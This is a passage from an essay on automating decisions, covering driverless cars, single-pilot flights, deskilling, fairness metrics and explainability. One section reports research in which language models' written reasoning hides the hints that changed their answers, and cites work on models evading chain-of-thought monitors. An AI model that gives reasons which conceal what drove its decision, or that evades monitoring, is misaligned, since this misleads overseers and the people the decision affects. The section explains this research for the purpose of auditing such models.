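Human drivers often cause failures because they get drunk, tired or distracted. Automating the driving removes those errors, but it also removes any good judgement the drivers had.

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, publishes its own crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that caused death or serious injury was 95% lower. Waymo's cars had about 3 of these crashes, and would have had about 58 at the human rate. That gap is too wide to be chance, but with so few crashes the exact percentage could easily change.

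Waymo takes its human crash rates from police records for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury figures upwards because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes. It does not adjust for time of day, and the data include little driving in snow. The human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The result suggests that replacing the present mix of drivers with Waymo's software makes the roads safer, but doesn't establish that the software drives better than a sober, alert person in a new car.

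Researchers outside the company found a smaller but still large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68% reduction in the kind of crashes that people report to the police, and an 81% reduction in injury crashes. Companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers used written reports to decide which incidents a person would have reported, which left only 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

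The IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo's competitors do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate whether their cars are equally safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two more limits of the study. Waymo's cars stayed off freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often travelled empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Empty cars could explain some of the fall in injuries but much less of the fall in total crashes.

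Crash rates also miss failures that hurt no one. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December Waymo announced a recall to update its software, but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

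Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after both a November software update and the recall. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars, the latest on 12 January. According to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, officials told a local broadcaster that human drivers were responsible for the vast majority of several thousand violations in Austin that school year. But those were separate lapses by different people, whereas Waymo's cars shared software. A fault in how it recognises a stopped bus can recur in any city where the cars run, and a child may eventually be crossing when it does.

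Keeping a person in the driving seat to supervise may not solve the problem. The IIHS points out that drivers who supervise partly automated cars lose focus because the task is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much.

### One pilot in the cockpit

Airline flying, by contrast, is already extremely safe with human pilots. Aircraft makers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other rests, so airlines would need fewer pilots on board. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations*, a study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2025, concluded that there was not enough evidence that such flights, with current cockpits, would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty.

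Autopilots already do most of the flying in cruise, so the second pilot is seldom needed at the controls. The study raised concerns about what happens when the routine breaks down. A lone pilot may fall asleep or become ill with nobody there to notice. A colleague woken in an emergency needs time to become fully alert and understand the situation. Nobody cross-checks the actions of a pilot who is on duty alone.

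A driverless taxi in difficulty can usually pull over and stop, although stopping in the wrong place is dangerous too. An airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. It is also harder to get evidence that an airliner design is safe. Waymo could demonstrate an improvement in injury crashes because human drivers have several per million miles, but airline accidents are so rare that a considerably more dangerous design could go years without one. Crash statistics would come too late, so EASA has to judge the design by analysing what could go wrong.

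### Skill as a fallback

The pilot on duty has to be able to fly the aircraft when the autopilot can't. People lose skills they don't practise, and reliable automation gives them less practice. In Srivastava and Sah's terms, P(H | F, A) can rise over the years even if the organisation changes neither its software nor its procedures, because the people who are supposed to catch failures get worse at it.

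Some evidence from medicine suggests that this can happen quickly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced such a system and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

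The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced, but the study did not randomly assign them to work with or without AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, one might expect the AI to have made up more of the loss. The result is best treated as a warning that calls for a randomised trial.

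Even a modest loss of skill can remove the reason for keeping people in a process. When the benefits agency's software is unsure about a claim, the agency pays $20 for a caseworker to decide it, which reduces the chance of error from 17% to 10%. At $500 an error, that reduction is worth $35, for a net gain of $15. If caseworkers lose practice and their error rate on these claims rises to 13%, the reduction is worth only $20 and the gain disappears. A person would still decide every doubtful claim, and the agency's procedures would look as safe as before. To detect the decline, the agency would have to keep measuring how well its caseworkers decide without the software's help.

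## Fairness: the same rule for everyone against attention to the individual case

The benefits agency's error rates so far are averages over all claimants, and an average can improve while one group does worse. So besides treating like cases alike and taking account of what is unusual in a case, a fair process may need to make mistakes at similar rates for different groups.

Removing people usually helps an organisation treat like cases alike, because human decisions are inconsistent. It usually reduces attention to unusual circumstances, because software can use only the facts that its designers provided for. It may widen or narrow the gap in error rates between groups, depending on whether the software's errors are spread less or more evenly across groups than the caseworkers' errors were.

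### Who gets the errors

When the agency moves from caseworkers to full automation, wrong decisions fall from 8% of claims to 5%, but only group A benefits.

| | Caseworkers decide | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: errors in 90,000 claims | 7,100 (7.9%) | 3,900 (4.3%) |
| Group B: errors in 10,000 claims | 900 (9%) | 1,100 (11%) |
| All claims | 8,000 (8%) | 5,000 (5%) |

Claimants in group B were slightly more likely than claimants in group A to get a wrong decision from caseworkers, and are about two and a half times as likely to get one from the software.

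The software applies the same rule to both groups. In each group, it gets 2% of claims wrong when its confidence is high and 17% when it is low. But its confidence is low on 60% of group B's claims and about 16% of group A's, perhaps because people in group B more often have irregular earnings or incomplete records. An auditor who checked only that the code ignored group membership would miss group B's higher overall error rate.

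The agency could avoid group B's loss and keep group A's gain by automating only the claims that software decides better. Automation could also have narrowed the gap between the groups. If prejudiced caseworkers had been getting 20% of group B's claims wrong, the same software would have cut that group's errors by almost half.

### Why fairness measures conflict

An agency's overall error rate combines refusals of eligible people with payments to ineligible people, although these mistakes affect people very differently. An organisation that counts them separately may be unable to make every measure that seems to matter equal across groups.

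A public dispute about this began in 2016 over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Harkens, 2019) reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

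Both claims were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
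- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

To illustrate the identity with numbers of people, suppose a group has 10,000 members and a base rate of 50%, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3. Of the 5,000 who will reoffend, the tool flags 70%, or 3,500. Since 80% of its flags are right, another 875 must be wrong. Those 875 come from the 5,000 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 17.5%.

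Suppose a second group of 10,000 has a base rate of 20%, with the same PPV and FNR. The tool correctly flags 1,400 of the 2,000 future reoffenders and wrongly flags 350 of the 8,000 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 4.4%. A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the rating is equally reliable in both.

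Equalising the false positive rates creates a different inequality between the groups. If the designers let the second group's rate rise to 17.5%, only half of the flags in that group would be correct. If they cut the first group's rate to 4.4% and kept the PPV at 0.8, the tool would miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. The conflict disappears if the groups' base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

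In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Combined with ProPublica's error rates, these base rates imply that about 62% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk reoffended, close to what Northpointe claimed. The identity also applies to a judge who sorts defendants by intuition, so returning the decision to a person doesn't remove the conflict.

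### Making the choice openly

A judge never has to say which of these rates matters most, and may never have thought about it, but software designers have to set a threshold, and any threshold favours some measures over others. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes this as a general difference between traditional and automated bureaucracies. Traditional bureaucracies settle questions of value while making policy, usually without stating them, whereas an organisation that automates has to specify its goals.

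Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool to sort people it had just arrested into high, medium and low risk. The tool combined the votes of 509 decision trees, each a separate set of branching rules. Its designers considered it worse to rate a dangerous person as low risk than to overstate the risk from a harmless one, so they made the tool choose the higher category in borderline cases. The category mattered because police could deal with a medium-risk suspect out of court. Harkens objects that the police were deciding what counts as fair as a matter of policy, without a clear legal framework.

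Harkens could at least identify the choice, but he could not establish whether the makers of COMPAS had made a similar one, because the tool was proprietary. Organisations may also leave the decision to engineers, who may pick whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan argues that the software used to allocate donated organs has prioritised maximising the total benefit from transplants over other moral considerations, with little public debate. Somebody has to make such choices when software is used, but the public learns of them only if the organisation publishes them.

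### Predicting the wrong thing

All these measures compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, so they are only as reliable as that record. Organisations often cannot observe what they care about, so they have their software predict a measurable substitute, or proxy.

The best-known example is the American healthcare software that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for a programme of extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

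Across the whole sample, care for Black patients cost about 12% more a year than care for White patients, but Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses. Their costs were low relative to their illness because they had less access to care, so software could predict costs accurately and still underestimate how much help they needed. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

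A doctor who checks each recommendation is unlikely to discover a fault like this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see a model's output one patient at a time and cannot judge how it performs across a population. Detecting the bias requires a statistical audit with a better measure of need.

Giving the software more data may make its predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider tools that predict arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. This assumes that the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave. A model that includes the neighbourhood correctly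 predicts that this person is more likely to be arrested again. But it then gives the higher score to the person who is probably less likely to commit another crime, so it would predict crime better without the neighbourhood.

Under the researchers' general test, designers should leave out a piece of information if, after allowing for everything else in the model, it is associated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. But nobody has a full record of crimes, so designers have to make assumptions about the association with the true outcome. The same gap affects the COMPAS dispute, because the recorded base rates may partly reflect where police look for crime.

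### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam worked hard to automate fairly, and it let outsiders examine the result. Its Smart Check software took over from caseworkers the first screening of welfare applications, which picks out those that need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so an investigation is a burden even if it finds nothing. The software did not refuse anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch public Algorithm Register, one employee checked each application the software flagged, a second investigated and a third made the decision.

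The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefit claims. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity.

The first version was biased anyway, though the direction depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, gives four:

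| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other three measures. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

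This choice is reasonable but still leaves an inequality. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch needed investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, those who did not need investigation would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and a 37% chance if they were not.

To remove the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between a non-Western nationality and a case worth investigating, which reduced the model's reliance on characteristics correlated with nationality. In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost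 equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

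The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because the pilot included few people in each group.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager said the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating, although he and others wanted about another year to improve it. Screening went back to caseworkers, who the city's analysis had found were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Nobody can say which process was worse because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers'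 screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Adjusting error rates between groups could not have answered that objection, because it concerned what the city was entitled to do to any applicant.

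### When the same person is refused everywhere

Smart Check screened applicants for one city, but a commercial model may screen the same person for many organisations. Suppose that 10,000 qualified people each apply to three employers. If each employer's managers wrongly reject 20% of them, independently of the other employers, there are 6,000 wrong rejections, but only 80 people are rejected by all three. If the employers then adopt the same software, which wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, wrong rejections fall to 1,500, but all three employers reject the same 500 people.

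Each employer would see its own decisions become more accurate. Narayanan notes that definitions of fairness usually cover a single decision-making system, so they miss harms that arise across several.

A shared model can also turn a trivial quirk into a serious disadvantage. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A manager who is impressed by bookshelves can deprive an applicant of one job, but if every employer in a trade used a tool with that quirk, an applicant without a bookshelf could lose the chance of any job in that trade.

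The example exaggerates the contrast, since managers' rejections aren't fully independent. A prejudice that managers share can shut people out of a whole trade without any software. Employers who buy the same model may also set different thresholds, and a supplier can correct a known fault for all of them at once. But until somebody finds the fault, applying elsewhere won't help an applicant unless at least one employer lets a person reconsider the case.

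### Unusual cases and uneven discretion

Reconsidering a case helps only if the official may depart from the rule. An official facing an unusual case can ask what the rule is for and reinterpret it. A trained model applies the decision boundary it has already learned, sometimes with high confidence, and doesn't change until someone corrects or retrains it.

People bound to a detailed rulebook may do no better. Narayanan recounts how a Facebook moderator, Viana Ferguson, saw a photograph of a white family with a black child above a caption about a home needing a pet. There was no animal in the picture, and she understood the insult at once. She had no discretion to remove the post, and her manager refused to, apparently because the rules did not cover insults made by combining a picture with a caption.

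The usual objection to giving officials discretion is that it lets bias back in. Some evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores when setting bail. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, which Narayanan quotes, found that the change benefited white defendants more than black defendants. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. The score was no more racially biased than the judges' discretion had been.

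An invented example shows how this can happen. A rural county has 900 white and 100 black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. Rural judges respond to the scores by releasing an extra 10% of defendants of each race, and urban judges an extra 2%. Across both counties, releases rise by 100 among the 1,400 white defendants, or 7.1%, and by 20 among the 600 black defendants, or 3.3%. Each judge has treated the two races alike, but people with the same score now get different treatment depending on where police arrested them.

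The Kentucky finding therefore supports the objection, but it isn't evidence that judges set aside the scores because a defendant was black. A common policy on how to use the scores might have closed this gap, but training judges to recognise their own prejudice would not have.

Full automation would also have closed it, and the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities while reducing crime or jailing. Judges' overrides also often make predictions worse. In one study Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it did not have. But judges also depart from scores for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as the belief that young defendants are less to blame for their actions. A system that predicts only reoffending leaves such reasons out, whether or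 not people have a moral right to individual judgement.

The case against discretion is therefore strongest when a decision depends only on a prediction, and weaker when it also depends on facts or values that the software lacks. If officials can override the software's score, the score makes it easier to check how they use that power, because an organisation can compare people with the same score and see whether officials override it more often for one group or office than for another.

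## Explainability: what reasons an automated decision can give

A claimant who wants an official to override a decision needs to know the reason for it. If they receive only a refusal, they can't tell whether to send a missing payslip, correct a date of birth or challenge the rule itself.

The organisation running the software needs explanations too, because they help it find faults. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had come to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease even though it only describes the equipment. Such a network could do well in tests at one hospital but badly at another that labels its images differently.

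An explanation may also have to justify the use of power, and describing the calculation can't do that alone. Officials could have explained Robodebt's arithmetic in a sentence, but they had no lawful reason to treat an average as somebody's income.

### What a caseworker can offer

A caseworker can say which rule they applied and which evidence they doubted, answer questions, and change their mind during the conversation. But the reasons people give are not always what led them to decide. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When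 they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

Reasons for a benefits decision are harder to invent, because there are written criteria and a file to check them against. Even a reason the caseworker made up afterwards can be useful. If the caseworker says the claimant's savings were over the limit, the claimant can produce a bank statement, and the agency will have to apply the same limit to the next person. But such a reason is much less useful for finding faults, because a prejudiced caseworker who sincerely blames missing paperwork hides the prejudice from both the claimant and the agency.

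Organisations that use scores can give reasons of this kind too. American credit rules require lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

### Does accuracy cost interpretability?

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. A black box is a model whose workings outsiders cannot follow, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that organisations should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of building a black box and then a second model to explain it. Rudin also disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, saying it is often untrue for tables of records with meaningful columns, such as age, income or past offences.

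Her main example is COMPAS, the reoffending tool, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years if the person

- is male and aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- has more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

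(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the list gains a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they mistype 1% of answers, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

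Rudin also gives a general argument for expecting simple models that predict well. With a limited set of records, many different models usually predict almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The argument is most convincing when the outcome is hard to predict from the records, as reoffending is, because extra complexity then adds little accuracy. COMPAS is also a modest benchmark, because experts designed it without machine learning, though Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending no better than interpretable ones.

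She found something similar when she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the models helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and free text. A single pixel means nothing to a person, so an image has no short list of meaningful columns to build rules from. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she thinks it can take some forms that don't reduce accuracy. A claimant's letter is also difficult to reduce to columns. Staff could use it to fill in a form, but the form might have no field for the details that matter.

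When a simpler system is less accurate, the philosopher Alex John London would sometimes choose the more accurate one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors are justified in using such drugs because the drugs have been shown to work. London would likewise have hospitals test a diagnostic system carefully for a particular use and confine it to that use, which would also give some protection against failures like the X-ray network's.

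His argument applies less well to benefits. Doctors and patients mostly want the same result, and they can often see later whether a treatment worked. A refused claimant is in dispute with the agency, and if the refusal was wrong, the agency may never find out unless the claimant can contest it. Testing accuracy also requires correct answers to compare against, which in benefits work are usually other officials' decisions.

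Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. A regulator could then see whether using an interpretable model would have meant losing any accuracy.

### Explaining a refusal afterwards

Organisations that already use black boxes often try to explain individual results afterwards. Suppose the benefits agency has automated all its decisions and refuses any claim that scores below 0.55. One claimant has irregular earnings and a missing payslip, and scores 0.30. The same claim would score 0.60 with either problem alone and 0.70 with neither.

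Feature attribution divides the drop of 0.40 between the two facts. A common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each:

| | Effect of irregular earnings | Effect of missing payslip |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings added first | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Payslip added first | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| **Average** | **−0.20** | **−0.20** |

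If the agency reports these averages, the claimant may reason that sending the payslip would raise the score by 0.20, to 0.50, which is still a refusal, and give up. But the score would rise to 0.60 and the agency would pay. Although the averages are correct, they hide that the two problems lower the score mostly in combination. They also depend on which claim is used for comparison. If that claim already had irregular earnings, the whole drop would be due to the missing payslip.

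Another approach is to train a simple model to imitate the black box and use the simple model to explain the black box's decisions. Rudin objects that if the imitation matches the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading one explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Even a close imitation may use different facts. A tool that predicts reoffending might use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated, an imitation could reproduce the tool's results fairly well by using race, and a black defendant would then be wrongly told that the tool based its prediction on their race. Rudin thinks that ProPublica made this mistake when it built its own model of COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The gap in error rates that ProPublica found doesn't depend on that conclusion.

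A common way to explain an image classifier's decision is to highlight the areas of the image that most affected it. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not why it assigned one label rather than the other.

A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. To produce one for the refused claim, the agency would:

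1. decide which facts may change, leaving out those the claimant can't alter, such as age;
2. decide how to compare the size of different changes;
3. search for the smallest change that brings the score to at least 0.55.

Either supplying the payslip or having had regular earnings would bring this claim to 0.60. The claimant can act only on the payslip, so the designers need to rule out changes to past earnings in the first step. The agency can then write, "We would have paid this claim if you had sent the missing payslip." This explanation is more useful than the attribution and doesn't require the agency to disclose any code.

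An explanation that gives only the smallest change that would have reversed a decision can leave out other reasons for it. If a claimant isn't told that irregular earnings also counted, and an employer's mistake made them look irregular, the mistake stays on file. Rudin also notes that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since some borrowers could easily pay off $1,000 of debt and others could not.

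A counterfactual also treats the rule as given. Under Robodebt, a worker who had truthfully declared no income while on benefit was accused of hiding A$13,000. An accurate counterfactual would have been, "You would owe nothing if you had declared A$1,000 a fortnight." That declaration would have been false, and the explanation doesn't mention the actual fault, averaging.

### When a language model gives reasons

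Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks much more like a caseworker's explanation than a table of numbers does. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

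This result should worry a benefits agency, because a stray note that an earlier official suspected fraud might change a model's answer while the reasons sent to the claimant mention only a payslip.

Models also rationalise without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to reversed questions, such as whether film A came out before film B and whether B came out before A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed to mention the hints, so a low rate of contradictions doesn't establish that a model's reasons are complete.

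Written reasoning is probably more reliable when a model can't reach the answer without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough to require written steps. A model doesn't need written steps to follow a professor's hint about the answer.

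All these models are now old, so an agency would have to test the one it uses. It could change one fact in a claim and run the claim again. If the stated reason for a refusal is a missing payslip, and adding the payslip does not change the decision, the missing payslip was not decisive. The agency could repeat this test on thousands of claims, whereas a caseworker can't decide the same claim twice without remembering the first time.

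### Explanations and fair decisions

Some researchers hope that explanations will also make the people who use software fairer. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or refuse parole. Each participant made decisions in three conditions, in an order that varied between participants: alone, with AI advice, and with the same kind of advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers invented the advice and the charts, and made the advice right half the time.

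| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap in accuracy between black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions fairer, but the last row, which is not from their paper, suggests that chance could explain the result. It gives the average gap for unbiased participants who get 60% of decisions right. Someone judging only four candidates of each race can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, chance differences are smaller. The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so the study doesn't establish that the participants were biased or that the charts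 reduced their bias. The researchers say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the arithmetic suggests a large one.

They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% is oddly low, because half the candidates had gone on to reoffend and participants' decisions were right 60% of the time. Taken together, more than half of their refusals must therefore have been correct. Averaging individual participants' rates may have distorted the figure if some of them refused very few candidates.

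Participants rated the system less usable with the charts (65 out of 100) than with advice alone (73). A better test would give every participant the same number of decisions in each condition and use real advice.

### Openness and gaming

Organisations sometimes withhold reasons because people could use them to cheat. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review for mistakes and fraud. As recently as December 2024, minister Andrew Western told Parliament the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases (Western (2024), in *Universal Credit*). According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that staff will make every decision, but that some of the model's criteria must remain confidential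 to protect the benefit system.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, reported that 21% of reviews found a payment error, so about four in five of the people reviewed were being paid correctly. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the Department for Work and Pensions demands documents from these people with minimal explanation.

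Rudin doubts that secrecy is usually needed. She thinks a system that people can game is probably badly designed. If a lender reveals that less debt improves a credit score, borrowers may pay off debt and become safer borrowers. But disclosure works this way only if people improve their score by becoming better qualified. If a welfare department reveals that its software flags claims paid into bank accounts less than a month old, a fraudster can open an account five weeks early without becoming any more eligible. It is therefore reasonable for a department to keep some of its fraud checks secret, but this doesn't justify hiding the rules on who qualifies.

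Since 2021, the DWP has used an older model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. In the public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withholds the model's architecture, its datasets and how often it uses the model. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counts 17 redacted fields. Someone refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain, but there is no such route for redactions in these records.

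The department also doesn't tell its own caseworkers which requests the model flagged. They see no risk scores, and the department mixes the flagged requests with randomly chosen ones. This is a sensible protection against automation bias, since caseworkers can't defer to a score they haven't seen, but it also means they can't tell a claimant why the department selected their request.

A claimant can challenge a refusal without knowing the selection criteria, because the caseworker has to decide on the evidence. But they can't challenge unfair selection, which only an audit of many cases can detect. The department's own analysis found that the model was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. Trendall reports that age was the only legally protected characteristic for which the department could fully measure discrimination. Independent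 auditors with access to the confidential criteria could examine such patterns without helping fraudsters, if the department collected the data they needed.

Outside fraud control, Australia's aged-care system also uses unpublished scoring rules, and private companies often claim that their models are trade secrets.

### A right to an explanation

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as inadequate. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what that included.

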